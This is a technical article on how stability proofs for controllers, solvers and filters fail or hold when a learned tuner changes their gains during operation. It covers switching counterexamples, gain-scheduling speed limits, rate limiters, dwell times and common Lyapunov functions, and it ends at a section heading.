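# Formal guarantees for verified components whose parameters are set by an untrusted model

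## What a certificate says about settings

Some engineering software comes with a mathematical proof of how it will behave. For example, a controller may be proven to bring a room to a chosen temperature and hold it there, a solver to return an answer within a stated distance of the true one, and a filter to block commands that would drive a robot into a wall. These components have adjustable parameters, and increasingly a learned model sets them while the component runs. The proof then applies only if the parameters satisfy its assumptions, and a common assumption, rarely stated, is that they never change.

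A verified component is any controller, solver, sampler or filter with a proved property, and its certificate is the proved statement and its assumptions. A setting is the values of the component's adjustable parameters at a given moment. The tuner is the model that chooses the settings, and the permitted set contains every setting the interface lets the tuner choose.

### A heating loop with a learned tuner

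The most familiar case is a heating valve run by a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller. The controller takes the gap between the wanted and the measured temperature, the accumulated gap, and the gap's rate of change, and multiplies each by its own number, called a gain. The sum determines how far the valve opens. The three gains together are the setting. Given a model of the room, an engineer can prove which gains make the temperature settle and which make it swing more and more widely.

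Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, describe a neural network that takes over setting the gains of an existing controller. The network, trained by reinforcement learning, observes how the loop responds and writes new gains, but it never commands the valve. They compare four ways of attaching a learned model to a building and rate this one the least invasive, because it needs only a temperature reading and write access to the gains.

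Engineers want such a tuner because manual tuning is crude. In the practice the review reports, a technician raises the gain until the loop starts to oscillate, then cuts it to about half that value. The result suits the conditions at the time, but a plant's response changes with its load, and gains that suit one load can leave the loop sluggish or unstable at another. Retuning during operation can help a good deal. In *Data-Driven Adaptive PID Control Based on Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Ito and Wasa (2025) simulated a two-jointed robot arm and used a neural-network model of it to recompute the PID gains every 0.2 seconds. The joints settled in 5.43 and 11.26 seconds, compared with 38.39 and 36.18 seconds with fixed gains. They had chosen the fixed gains for stability near the target position, so fixed gains tuned for speed might have narrowed the difference.

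### What "untrusted" assumes

Calling the tuner untrusted means assuming nothing about it beyond what the interface enforces. It may output any permitted setting at any time, and it may change the setting at every step. It may also base each choice on the current state of the system, so it may choose the worst possible setting for that state. An untrusted tuner need not be malicious. It may be a network operating under conditions absent from its training data, or one trained on a badly designed reward.

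The assumption is severe because nobody can prove a milder one. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees for each family of learning methods and lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from reward without a model of the system.

In practice, the interface is often a simple clip. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a learned policy changes all three PID gains at every time step, and the controller clips each gain to a fixed range "to preserve closed-loop safety". This range is the permitted set. Whether clipping guarantees safety depends on what has been proved about the gains within the range, and on whether the proof covers gains that change over time.

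### Stability, Lyapunov functions, invariant sets and error bounds

Suppose a system's state is a single number, such as a room's deviation from its target temperature. If that number halves at every step, then $x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k)$, where $k$ counts the steps, and a deviation of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, 2, 1 and on towards zero. Control theorists call a system stable when states that start near the resting point stay near it, and asymptotically stable when they also return to it. Here, "stable" means asymptotically stable.

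Proofs of stability usually use a Lyapunov function because nobody can check every possible trajectory. Like the energy of a pendulum with friction, this function is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and each step reduces it by an amount that depends on the distance from the resting point. If such a function exists, the state must approach the resting point. For the halving system, $x^2$ works because each step cuts it to a quarter.

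An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. The interval from −1 to 1 is invariant here. Safety proofs rely on such sets because a system that starts in an invariant set with no dangerous states never reaches one. A Lyapunov function automatically provides invariant sets, since a system whose energy only falls cannot leave the region where the energy is below a given level.

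An error bound is a proven limit on the distance between a result and its correct value. Suppose the room's deviation halves at each step, but draughts also push it up or down by at most 0.1 degrees. The effect of each draught halves at every later step, so their combined effect is at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which adds up to 0.2 degrees. After $k$ steps the deviation is therefore at most $0.5^k$ times its initial size, plus 0.2 degrees. The first term shrinks towards zero, and the second depends on the size of the disturbance. Control theorists call this pattern input-to-state stability.

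The factor was fixed at 0.5 in all of these arguments, but in a real component it depends on the setting.

### One setting, every fixed setting, every sequence

Once a tuner can change the setting, the sentence "the component is stable" has three possible meanings:

1. The component is stable at one setting, the one that the engineer analysed, provided nobody changes it.
2. The component is stable at every setting in the permitted set, provided the setting, whichever it is, never changes. This is a fixed-setting guarantee.
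3. The component is stable under every sequence of settings from the permitted set, where each step may bring a new choice. This is an any-sequence guarantee.

An any-sequence guarantee includes the fixed-setting guarantee, since holding one setting forever is one of the sequences. A fixed-setting guarantee does not imply an any-sequence guarantee, because it consists of a separate proof for each constant setting, and none of those proofs covers a component whose setting changes.

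Only the any-sequence guarantee, which holds for every sequence of permitted settings, is suitable for an untrusted tuner. At least in a system without randomness, it also covers a tuner that reacts to the state, because the tuner's choices still form a sequence of permitted settings.

Much current practice checks settings one at a time. In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026), language-model agents propose gains, and each candidate goes through a Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard algebraic check of whether a loop with constant gains is stable. That is the right test if the gains then stay constant. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues write their tuner's update with a projection onto a set of gains "that preserves closed-loop stability", which rules out destabilising gains but does not restrict switching between stabilising ones. Their tuner acts only once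 per tuning episode, many time steps apart, which makes instability less likely but does not rule it out. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control* (2026) also starts from a table of stabilising gains but adds a dwell time, a minimum period for which the drone must keep each choice.

### Two stable gains that fail together

A small example shows how much can go wrong between two good settings. The state now has two coordinates, $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and the plant (the thing under control) follows $x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k) + u(k)$, where $u$ is the controller's command. Left alone, the plant halves both coordinates at every step. The controller computes $u = Kx$, and the tuner may pick either of two gain matrices:

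$$K_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$K_1$ adds twice the second coordinate to the first, and $K_2$ adds twice the first to the second. Together with the plant's own halving they give the closed loops

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

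A matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it scales the directions it does not turn. If the matrix never changes, the system is stable, meaning its state decays to zero, exactly when every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size. Both $A_1$ and $A_2$ have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, which is well below 1, so both are stable and the fixed-setting guarantee covers the whole permitted set.

Now let the tuner alternate. One step with $K_1$ and one with $K_2$ multiply the state by

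$$A_2A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 4.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are about 4.49 and 0.014. The larger one soon dominates, and the state grows about 4.49-fold every two steps. Starting from (0, 1), the three policies run as follows:

| Step | $K_1$ held | $K_2$ held | $K_1$ and $K_2$ in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
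| 2 | (2, 0.25) | (0, 0.25) | (1, 4.25) |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.13) | (0, 0.13) | (9, 2.13) |
| 4 | (1, 0.06) | (0, 0.06) | (4.5, 19.06) |
| 5 | (0.63, 0.03) | (0, 0.03) | (40.38, 9.53) |
| 6 | (0.38, 0.02) | (0, 0.02) | (20.19, 85.52) |

After twenty steps the second coordinate of the alternating run exceeds three million. With $K_1$ held, both coordinates are by then below 0.0001.

In the column for $K_1$, the first coordinate climbs from 0 to 2 before it decays, because $K_1$ copies twice the second coordinate into the first. Eigenvalues fix the long-run rate of decay but allow temporary growth like this. Under $K_1$ alone the growth is brief, since the second coordinate halves at every step and nothing replenishes it. $K_2$ replenishes it by copying twice the enlarged first coordinate into the second, which $K_1$ then copies, doubled again, into the first. When the two gains alternate, each one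 amplifies the growth the other produced, and this growth outweighs the decay.

No other sequence does worse in the long run than alternation. Neither gain can lengthen any state by more than a factor of about 2.12 (the square root of 4.49) in one step, and alternation reaches that factor at every step. A state that points along (1, 4.24) leaves the step with $K_1$ pointing along (4.24, 1), the direction that $K_2$ stretches most. Ninite and Jungers (2026), in *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates*, state the general rule that the worst growth per step over all sequences, called the joint spectral radius, must be below 1. Any repeating pattern gives a lower bound on this radius, and here the two-step pattern gives its exact value. Ahmadi, de Klerk and Hall (2017), in *Polynomial Norms*, use a more extreme pair, equal to $K_1$ and $K_2$ without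 the plant's 0.5. Either matrix alone reduces every state to zero within two steps, but alternating them doubles the state at each step.

The fixed-setting proofs are correct. Valid Lyapunov functions are $V_1 = x_1^2 + 16x_2^2$ for $K_1$ and $V_2 = 16x_1^2 + x_2^2$ for $K_2$. When $K_2$ takes the state from (2, 0.5) to (1, 4.25), $V_2$ falls from 64.25 to 34.06, as its proof requires, but $V_1$ rises from 8 to 290. The proofs use different measures of energy, and neither limits how much its own measure can rise under the other setting.

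The failure doesn't require a hostile tuner. Suppose both coordinates are positive errors, and at each step the tuner follows a rule that sounds sensible, choosing the gain that leaves whichever error is currently larger as small as possible. When $x_2$ is larger, $K_1$ would halve it, whereas $K_2$ would halve it and then add twice $x_1$, so the tuner picks $K_1$. That step makes $x_1$ the larger error, so the tuner picks $K_2$ next, and it goes on alternating between the two gains forever.

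Shamma and Athans, in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, describe the same mechanism for controllers in general, with instability arising when changes of setting keep the state always in a phase of temporary growth. If no setting allows such growth, using the same measure of size for every setting, the settings can change arbitrarily fast. Otherwise, sufficiently slow changes are still harmless. Instability also requires the growth phases to line up in direction, so a component with large temporary growth does not necessarily fail.

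The same problem arises with whole neural controllers as with gain matrices. In *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026) observe that replacing one stabilising controller with another can destabilise the loop. For a plant that is already stable, they admit a new controller only when the state is close enough to rest. The more strongly the new controller can amplify its inputs, the closer the state has to be.

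### Why trial runs do not settle the matter

A single bad sequence of settings refutes a guarantee that covers any sequence, but good sequences are much weaker evidence for one. In Ito and Wasa's second simulation, of a mass on a spring with a damper, the system tracked its target closely for a minute with moving gains. Yet they found that some of the gains in use after 20 seconds would be unstable if held constant. When they froze the gains at their 25-second values and added a constant disturbance, the response diverged. A successful run with moving gains is therefore no evidence for a guarantee about fixed settings either.

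Testing every repeating pattern of settings is enough for systems with a two-dimensional state, but Morris (2025), in *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability*, proved that it is not enough in four dimensions or more. He combined two copies of a two-dimensional system in which only one repeating pattern, with one particular period, keeps the state from dying away. The second copy runs faster or slower by an irrational factor, so no single period works for both. Every constant setting and every repeating pattern then brings the state to rest, but a certain pattern that never quite repeats keeps it going. The failure is mild because the state stays bounded, but testing every repeating pattern would miss it.

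A computer can quickly decide whether a system with one fixed matrix is stable. But as Ahmadi and colleagues note, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the worst-case growth for a set of matrices is at most 1, even when the set has only two members. Researchers therefore look for certificates that are sufficient to show stability, and a failed search leaves the question open.

### What to ask of each component

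When a tuner sets the parameters of a verified component, the proof should cover every setting the tuner is permitted to choose. Clipping each gain to a fixed range is easy to implement, but it helps only if the proof covers every combination of gains within those ranges.

The guarantee also depends on whether the settings may change during operation, and if so, how fast, how often and in response to what. In the two-gain example, the certificate covers both gains, and the guarantee fails only because the gain can change during operation.

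Finally, the risk from a poor setting depends on whether the result can be checked before it is used. A solver's answer can be substituted into the equations it should satisfy, and if that check is sound, a poor setting wastes time but does not cause a wrong answer to be accepted. A command to a valve or a rotor, however, has already acted by the time its effect is visible.

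## Gain scheduling: stable at every fixed setting, unstable when the setting moves

In the two-gain example, the tuner jumps between settings at every step. Engineers who change gains during operation usually do it gradually, following a measured quantity such as airspeed, and they call this gain scheduling. Gradual change can also destabilise a loop that is stable at every setting along the way. The loop stays stable if the gains change slowly enough, and a short theorem gives a safe rate.

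### Gain scheduling in aircraft and process plants

Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture slides, *Gain Scheduling*, apply the technique to a valve whose flow is not proportional to its opening. With one fixed gain, the loop is either too slow or unstable. In their aircraft example, the gains of the pitch controller, which raises and lowers the nose, depend on Mach number, airspeed and height.

Leith and Leithead, in *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design*, describe the usual procedure. The designer picks several operating points, approximates the plant at each one with a linear model, and designs a linear controller for each model as if the operating point never changed. The designer then interpolates between these controllers, usually linearly, and adds operating points until the behaviour in between is satisfactory. In operation, the controller measures the scheduling variable, which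 identifies the operating point, and looks up its gains. The procedure is popular because linear design methods are mature and safety certification often relies on them.

Gain scheduling works in jet engines, submarines and aircraft, but Shamma and Athans pointed out that every local design assumes a constant scheduling variable, when in operation the variable changes. The scheduled system therefore may not have the stability, robustness or performance of the local designs. Designers had relied on extensive simulation to check for these properties.

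### A stable system that grows when its setting turns

In continuous time, the equation $\dot{x} = Ax$ gives the rate at which the state changes. If $A$ is constant, the system is stable exactly when every eigenvalue has a negative real part. The real part is a growth rate per second, so a value of −0.25 means the state shrinks roughly as $e^{-0.25t}$.

Shamma and Athans illustrate the problem with a system that Vrabel (2019), in *A note on uniform exponential stability of linear periodic time-varying systems*, writes out with its solution:

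$$A(t) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 + a\cos^2 t & 1 - a\sin t\cos t \\ -1 - a\sin t\cos t & -1 + a\sin^2 t \end{pmatrix},$$

where $a$ is a positive constant. The eigenvalues are

$$\frac{a - 2 \pm \sqrt{a^2 - 4}}{2}$$

and do not depend on $t$. For every $a$ below 2 their real part is negative, and at $a = 1.5$ it is −0.25. A designer who froze the system at any moment would find it stable, with the same decay rate each time. But when $t$ runs, one solution is

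$$x(t) = e^{(a-1)t}\begin{pmatrix} \cos t \\ -\sin t \end{pmatrix}.$$

At $a = 1.5$ this solution grows as $e^{0.5t}$, which is about 23-fold for every full turn of 6.3 seconds.

Splitting the matrix in two makes the cause visible:

$$A(t) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} + a\,vv^{\mathsf T}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} \cos t \\ -\sin t \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix can represent a fixed plant, which on its own shrinks the state at rate 1 while turning it clockwise at one radian per second. The second term can represent a controller that pushes the state outward along the direction $v$ with strength $a$, where the angle of $v$ is the setting. If the angle is fixed, the state keeps turning past $v$ and gets the full push only when the two line up. The push therefore averages half its strength, and the net growth rate is −1 + 0.75 = −0.25. If $v$ turns with the state and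 stays lined up with it, the full push acts all the time, and the net growth rate is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5.

Feedback that pushes outward is an unusual design, but it passes a fixed-setting stability test at every angle. A tuner that always pointed $v$ at the current state would produce exactly this growth.

Josić and Rosenbaum, in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*, show that the well-known examples of this kind all come from rotating one stable matrix at a constant speed. The system has constant coefficients in a frame that rotates with the matrix, so its eigenvalues in that frame determine whether it is stable. For the matrix above with $a = 1.5$, their formula gives instability at clockwise speeds between about 0.29 and 1.71 radians per second. The system is stable at slower clockwise speeds, and also at faster ones, because $v$ then runs ahead of the state.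 It is stable at any anticlockwise speed. An engineer who tested only a few speeds could easily miss the unstable range, and an untrusted tuner is free to choose a speed inside it.

### How slow is slow enough

Shamma and Athans calculate a speed of change that is slow enough to be safe. Their theorem needs two constants that hold for every frozen system, that is, for every value the matrix $A$ takes along the way:

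$$|e^{At}| \le m\,e^{-\lambda t} \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

Here $e^{At}$ is the matrix that carries the state forward by $t$ seconds when $A$ is constant, and the bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. The constant $\lambda$ is a guaranteed decay rate. The constant $m$ limits the temporary growth before the decay takes over. Suppose also that $A$ changes by at most $L$ per second. If, for some $\eta$ between 0 and $\lambda$,

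$$L \le \frac{(\lambda - \eta)^2}{4m\ln m},$$

then the moving system satisfies $|x(t)| \le m\,e^{-\eta t}|x(0)|$. It remains stable but may decay more slowly, at rate $\eta$ instead of $\lambda$. The theorem limits only the speed of the change, so over time $A$ may travel any distance among the matrices that share these constants.

The proof cuts time into blocks of length $T = 2\ln m/(\lambda - \eta)$ and compares the true system in each block with one frozen at the start of the block. Within a block, $A$ strays from its starting value by at most $LT$, and the speed limit keeps this below $(\lambda - \eta)/(2m)$. By a standard lemma, an error of size $k$ in $A$ costs at most $mk$ of the decay rate. The state therefore grows by a factor of at most $m$ and decays at a rate of at least $(\lambda + \eta)/2$. At the end of the block the two effects combine to

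$$m\,e^{-(\lambda+\eta)T/2} = e^{-\eta T}.$$

The block is just long enough for the decay to cancel the growth, so growth never accumulates from one block to the next.

For $m = 2$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0$, the limit is $1/(8\ln 2)$, or about 0.18 per second. Each block lasts 1.39 seconds, $A$ changes by at most 0.25 within it, and the decay rate falls from 1 to 0.5. At the limit, the theorem guarantees only that the state never exceeds twice its initial size. At any lower speed, the state also decays to zero. Keeping half of the original decay rate ($\eta = 0.5$) lowers the limit by a factor of four, to about 0.045 per second.

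The limit depends heavily on the temporary growth. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0$, it is 2.4 for $m = 1.1$ and 0.011 for $m = 10$. As $m$ approaches 1, $\ln m$ approaches zero and the limit rises without bound. At $m = 1$ no setting allows any temporary growth, so the settings may change at any speed. The turning example has this property when $a$ is below 1, because the push is then weaker than the plant's decay in every direction. When $m = 1$, the length of the state is a Lyapunov function common to all settings.

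### What the speed limit costs

The theorem's condition is sufficient but can be far too strict. In the turning example with $a = 1.5$, the best constants are $\lambda = 0.25$ and $m = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, which give a limit of 0.006 per second. At one radian per second the matrix changes at a rate of 1.5, about 250 times the limit, so the theorem rightly gives no guarantee. But it also gives none at any turning speed above 0.004 radians per second, although steady turning is harmless up to 0.29. Part of this gap exists because the theorem covers every way of moving the setting, not just steady turning. The rest exists because the proof assumes the worst possible growth in every block.

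The limit is even stricter when less is known about the frozen systems. Vrabel quotes an older criterion that uses only the eigenvalues and the overall size of $A$. For the same example, this criterion allows a change of roughly 0.00001 per second.

The theorem as stated covers only stability. Shamma and Athans (1991), in *Guaranteed Properties of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-varying Plants*, prove that performance and robustness to modelling errors also survive sufficiently slow change. Leith and Leithead add that the scheduled system keeps the full robustness of the fixed designs only as the permitted speed of change approaches zero. They also report that engineers often cite slow-variation results to justify a design but rarely calculate the speed limit, perhaps because the quantities in it are hard to evaluate. An engineer who cites the theorem without calculating this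 limit is assuming that the scheduling variable changes slowly enough. That may be reasonable for an aircraft's altitude, but nothing supports it for the output of a neural network.

*Robustness of Uncertain Switching Nonlinear Feedback Systems against Large Time-Variation* (Sung, Patil and Safonov, 2020) relaxes the limit by bounding the average change over a window of time. Its condition allows occasional large jumps if there is little change for long enough around them, and even allows brief periods with a destabilising controller. This suits adaptive systems, which tend to stay still for long stretches and then change abruptly.

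### When the plant itself varies

A second well-known example comes from Shamma and Athans's *Gain Scheduling* (1992). MathWorks' *Gain-Scheduled LQG Controller*, a documentation page for the company's MATLAB software, reproduces it. The plant is

$$\ddot{y} + 0.2\,\dot{y} + (1 + 0.5p)\,y = u,$$

which describes a lightly damped mass on a spring whose stiffness varies between 0.5 and 1.5 as the parameter $p$ moves between −1 and 1. The controller knows $p$ and computes the appropriate gains for each value. For every constant $p$, the output reaches a new target in under a second without overshoot. When $p$ follows $\cos 2t$, the loop becomes unstable.

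The MathWorks page contrasts this with a slow run, in which $p$ follows $\cos 0.02t$ and the response stays good. But that run lasts only ten seconds, during which $p$ moves from 1 to 0.98, so it is close to a test of a fixed setting and gives little evidence about the response when $p$ moves slowly across its whole range.

This example is also weaker evidence about tuners than the turning matrix, because here the plant varies as well as the controller. Bernhardsson and Åström note that when $p$ follows $\cos 2t$, the plant is unstable even without a controller. Its natural frequency is about one radian per second, and varying its stiffness at twice that frequency adds energy to the oscillation. The design procedure doesn't reveal this instability because it covers only constant values of $p$, and the plant is stable at each of them. A tuner that changes only the controller's gains cannot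 cause this particular failure, although the controller it adjusts may well be controlling such a plant.

*Gain Scheduling using Time-varying Kalman Filter for a class of LPV Systems*, by Cha, Rotkowitz and Anderson, describes a remedy for fast variation from the same 1992 article. The controller contains an estimator, which reconstructs the state from measurements. The controller computes the estimator's gains by solving a differential equation while the plant runs, rather than looking them up for the current $p$, so the gains reflect how $p$ has been moving. This handles fast changes but requires heavy computation, and Cha and colleagues replace most of it with stored solutions and a formula for moving between them. The method suits a measured physical parameter, but it leaves a learned tuner little to decide because the differential equation determines the estimator's gains.

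### Two forms of the same controller

Two versions of a controller with internal memory can behave identically at every fixed setting but differently once the setting moves. The integral part of a PID controller is a simple example. One version multiplies the error $e$ by the gain $K$ and then accumulates the product. The other accumulates the error first and multiplies the total, $z$, by $K$. If $K$ is constant, both give the same command. Suppose the accumulated error is 10, the current error is zero, and the tuner raises $K$ from 1 to 2. The first version's command stays at 10, while the second's jumps to 20 even though nothing in the plant has changed.

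Differentiating the second version's command shows where the two part ways:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(Kz) = Ke + \dot{K}z.$$

The first version has only the term $Ke$. The extra term, $\dot{K}z$, is zero when the gain is constant, so analyzing the system at fixed settings cannot reveal it.

Shamma and Athans state the general rule for changing a controller's coordinates, which means replacing its internal state $x_k$ with $w = T(\theta)x_k$, where $\theta$ is the setting and $T(\theta)$ is an invertible matrix. The new description behaves exactly like the old one at every fixed setting, but when the setting moves, the two agree only if the equation for $w$ includes the term $\dot{T}T^{-1}w$, which the standard conversion leaves out. The choice of coordinates also affects the constants $m$ and $\lambda$, sometimes greatly, so it can decide whether the system stays stable as the setting moves. In Leith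 and Leithead's wind turbine example, a poor choice of form can cancel the entire benefit of gain scheduling.

MathWorks' *Hidden Couplings in Gain-Scheduled Control* demonstrates the effect in simulation. The plant's output responds more weakly as it nears 1, so the controller raises its gains as the output rises. The loop is stable for targets of 0.3 and 0.7 when the integral gain is applied before the accumulator, but it oscillates indefinitely at 0.7 when the gain is applied after it. When the controller bases its gains on the target instead of the output, both versions are stable and perform identically, because the target stays constant after its initial step.

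The difference arises because gains that depend on the output create a second feedback loop. Wang, Tóth and Manchester (2019) derive the general form of the problem in *A Comparison of LPV Gain Scheduling and Control Contraction Metrics for Nonlinear Control*. The designer treats the scheduling variable as an external signal, then replaces it with a function of the measured state. This adds terms that the designer did not account for, and they can destabilise a loop that the designer had proved stable.

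A learned tuner that observes the loop and adjusts the gains always creates such a second loop. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that a tuner for heating and ventilation would mostly set the proportional and integral gains, since practitioners rarely use the derivative term. The position of the integral gain therefore matters in the systems they describe. A certificate for a tuned controller has to specify the controller's form as well as the range of its gains.

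### Limiting the speed of a tuner

Physics limits how fast an ordinary scheduling variable can change. An aircraft's airspeed can change only as fast as thrust and drag allow, and a tank's level only as fast as its pumps and valves allow. The engineer can estimate these limits but usually cannot change them. A tuner's output has no such physical limit and can cross the whole permitted set between two samples. But the output passes through software before it reaches the controller, and that software can limit how fast it changes.

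The simplest such limit is a rate limiter. At each update it moves the current setting towards the requested one by no more than a fixed amount. This limit holds whatever the tuner requests, so the slow-variation theorem applies and gives an any-sequence guarantee for all sequences that the limiter can produce.

The engineer sets the limit by converting the permitted speed of $A$ into a permitted speed for the gains. A gain that appears directly in one entry of $A$ has the same limit as $A$. With $m = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, such a gain may change by at most 0.18 per second, so a move of 9 units takes at least 50 seconds. If several gains move together, or the plant changes at the same time, they share this allowance. Every intermediate setting must also satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Two stabilising sets of gains may have destabilising ones between them, and a rate limiter would then move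 the controller slowly through those unstable settings.

With a dwell time, the controller jumps directly to the new setting and then holds it, which avoids both the long ramp and the intermediate settings. If the plant is linear and does not change, each jump introduces a growth factor of at most $m$, and holding the setting for longer than $\ln m/\lambda$ seconds cancels that factor. For $m = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the hold need only exceed 0.69 seconds, however large the jump. With these numbers, jumping and waiting allows much faster retuning than a gradual ramp, although a large jump may jolt the plant or take it outside the range where the linear model holds.

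Some recent learned schedulers include a limit of this kind. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) considers a learner that switches between feedback gains for a plant with initially unknown dynamics. It sets the minimum hold to a logarithm of possible growth divided by a decay rate, as in the simple calculation above. The length of the hold depends on both the old gain and the new one.

*Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control* uses a fixed dwell time, measured in time steps. The learner picks table entries that each contain all 14 gains, so it cannot mix gains from different entries. Whether the dwell time is long enough depends on the temporary growth and decay rate of the slowest entry.

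Other designs restrict the tuner, but not with a proven speed limit. In *Cross-Platform Learnable Fuzzy Gain-Scheduled Proportional-Integral-Derivative Controller Tuning via Physics-Constrained Meta-Learning* (2025), a reinforcement-learning agent adjusts a robot's proportional and derivative gains by relative amounts between −0.2 and 0.2. If these adjustments compound, ten successive maximum increases multiply a gain by about six, and the time this takes depends on how often the agent acts. The reward encourages the agent to keep the robot stable but does not prevent it from choosing a destabilising sequence of adjustments. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues do not list a speed limit among the requirements for their tuner. An installer could add one without retraining the tuner, but would need a model of the building to choose its value.

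## Controllers proved stable for every change of setting

A rate limiter or a dwell time protects a controller whose proof covers only constant settings. Other designs have a proof that covers every sequence of permitted settings, so the interface only has to keep the tuner's settings inside the permitted set. Most of these proofs either use one Lyapunov function that works for all settings or rely on a controller structure that keeps the tuner's choices out of the feedback loop.

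### One Lyapunov function for every setting

In the two-gain example, each gain has its own Lyapunov function, and a step that lowers one function can raise the other. If a single function falls under every permitted setting, the order and speed of the changes do not affect stability.

For a linear loop $\dot{x} = A(\theta)x$, where $\theta$ is the setting, engineers usually look for a function $V = x^{\mathsf T}Xx$. Here $X$ is a symmetric matrix that makes $V$ positive for every nonzero state. Along a trajectory $V$ changes at the rate $x^{\mathsf T}(A^{\mathsf T}X + XA)x$, so it falls under every setting if

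$$A(\theta)^{\mathsf T}X + XA(\theta) \prec 0 \quad \text{for every permitted } \theta.$$

The symbol $\prec 0$ means that multiplying the matrix on both sides by any nonzero vector $x$ gives a negative number. *Dynamic State-Feedback Control for LPV Systems* (Gießler, Strehle and colleagues, 2025) states the standard result that if a single $X$ satisfies the inequality for every setting in the permitted set, the state decays exponentially however fast the setting changes.

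A box of gains contains infinitely many settings, but checking its corners is enough if every entry of $A$ is a constant plus fixed multiples of the gains. For any given state, the rate of change of $V$ is then also a constant plus fixed multiples of the gains, so it takes its largest value over the box at a corner. If $V$ falls at every corner, it therefore falls throughout the box. The same argument works for any polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. Finding $X$ is a convex optimisation problem that standard software routinely solves at moderate sizes.

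Eigenvalues have no such corner rule. Halfway between the two gains of the two-gain example, the closed loop is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has an eigenvalue of 1.5. The loop is stable at both ends of the line between the gains, but in the middle the state grows by half at every step. An engineer who tests constant gains only at the corners of a range has not ruled out an unstable setting inside it.

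Gießler and colleagues apply the corner rule to a controller whose gains move during operation. They treat the gains as extra varying parameters alongside those of the plant. Their example is unstable without control:

$$\dot{x} = \begin{pmatrix} -\rho & 1 \\ -0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}x + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}u, \qquad u = -K_1x_1 - K_2x_2.$$

The plant parameter $\rho$ lies between 0.5 and 2, $K_1$ between −0.94 and −0.23, and $K_2$ between 4.49 and 5.97. Three ranges make eight corners, and the matrix

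$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 3.1 & -6.5 \\ -6.5 & 25.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

satisfies the inequality at all eight, which anyone can confirm by hand. An untrusted tuner may therefore pick any gains in the rectangle at any moment, even while $\rho$ jumps about. For this loop, clipping each gain to its range is a complete safeguard for stability. One remark in the paper reads as though it were enough for every constant gain in the rectangle to be stabilising, but the theorem also needs the eight inequalities.

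### What a shared function costs

A loop can be stable under every sequence of settings and still perform very poorly. At the corner with $\rho = 0.5$, $K_1 = -0.23$ and $K_2 = 4.49$, the published $X$ guarantees only that $V$ falls by about 0.7% per second. This is partly due to the setting, since even with everything held constant the slowest part of the state decays at only 2.7% per second. A tuner that stayed at this corner would satisfy the certificate, but the loop would be nearly useless.

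The shared function must also fall for combinations that a good tuner would avoid, such as gains that suit one plant condition applied in another. If no $X$ covers them all, the designer has to shrink the permitted set, which may exclude some of the best gains. Gießler and colleagues avoided this by choosing a rectangle that contains the optimal gains for every $\rho$. In a five-second simulation with a rapidly varying plant, their varying gains gave a cost of 12.46, about 5% lower than the 13.12 for a fixed average of the optimal gains at the two ends.

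The number of corners doubles with each added gain. Three PID gains give eight corners, but each entry in the quadrotor's gain table holds 14 gains, which would give 16,384 corners if they varied independently, before counting any variation in the plant. Also, some systems are stable under every sequence of settings even though no single quadratic $V$ works for every setting. For these, designers sometimes use functions with flat-sided level sets.

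Pakmehr, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2012), in *Gain Scheduling Control of Gas Turbine Engines*, found a shared function for a more realistic system, a small turboshaft engine that drives a propeller. They designed gains at five operating points between idle and full thrust and interpolated between them. They approximated the closed loop by linear models at 20 conditions, ten in equilibrium and ten in transition. A numerical solver found one six-by-six matrix that works for all 20. In simulation, the engine stayed stable as it accelerated from idle to cruise and returned to idle.

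The slow-variation theorem does not apply to that run. The closed-loop matrix changed at up to 1.01 per second, and Pakmehr and colleagues put the temporary-growth constant $m$ at about 497. At those values, the theorem requires every frozen loop to decay at more than 110 per second. But the matrix never lengthened any vector by a factor of more than 7.45 during the run, so no frozen loop could decay faster than 7.45 per second.

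The engine certificate has two gaps that matter for a learned tuner. First, it covers the real engine only if every linear approximation of the engine's behaviour lies within the polytope that the 20 models span, and a sample of 20 conditions cannot establish that. Second, each model pairs an engine condition with the gains that the schedule assigns to it, so the certificate might not cover a tuner that applies full-thrust gains at idle. Gießler and colleagues' eight corners include every pairing of condition and gains.

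### Lyapunov functions that move with the setting

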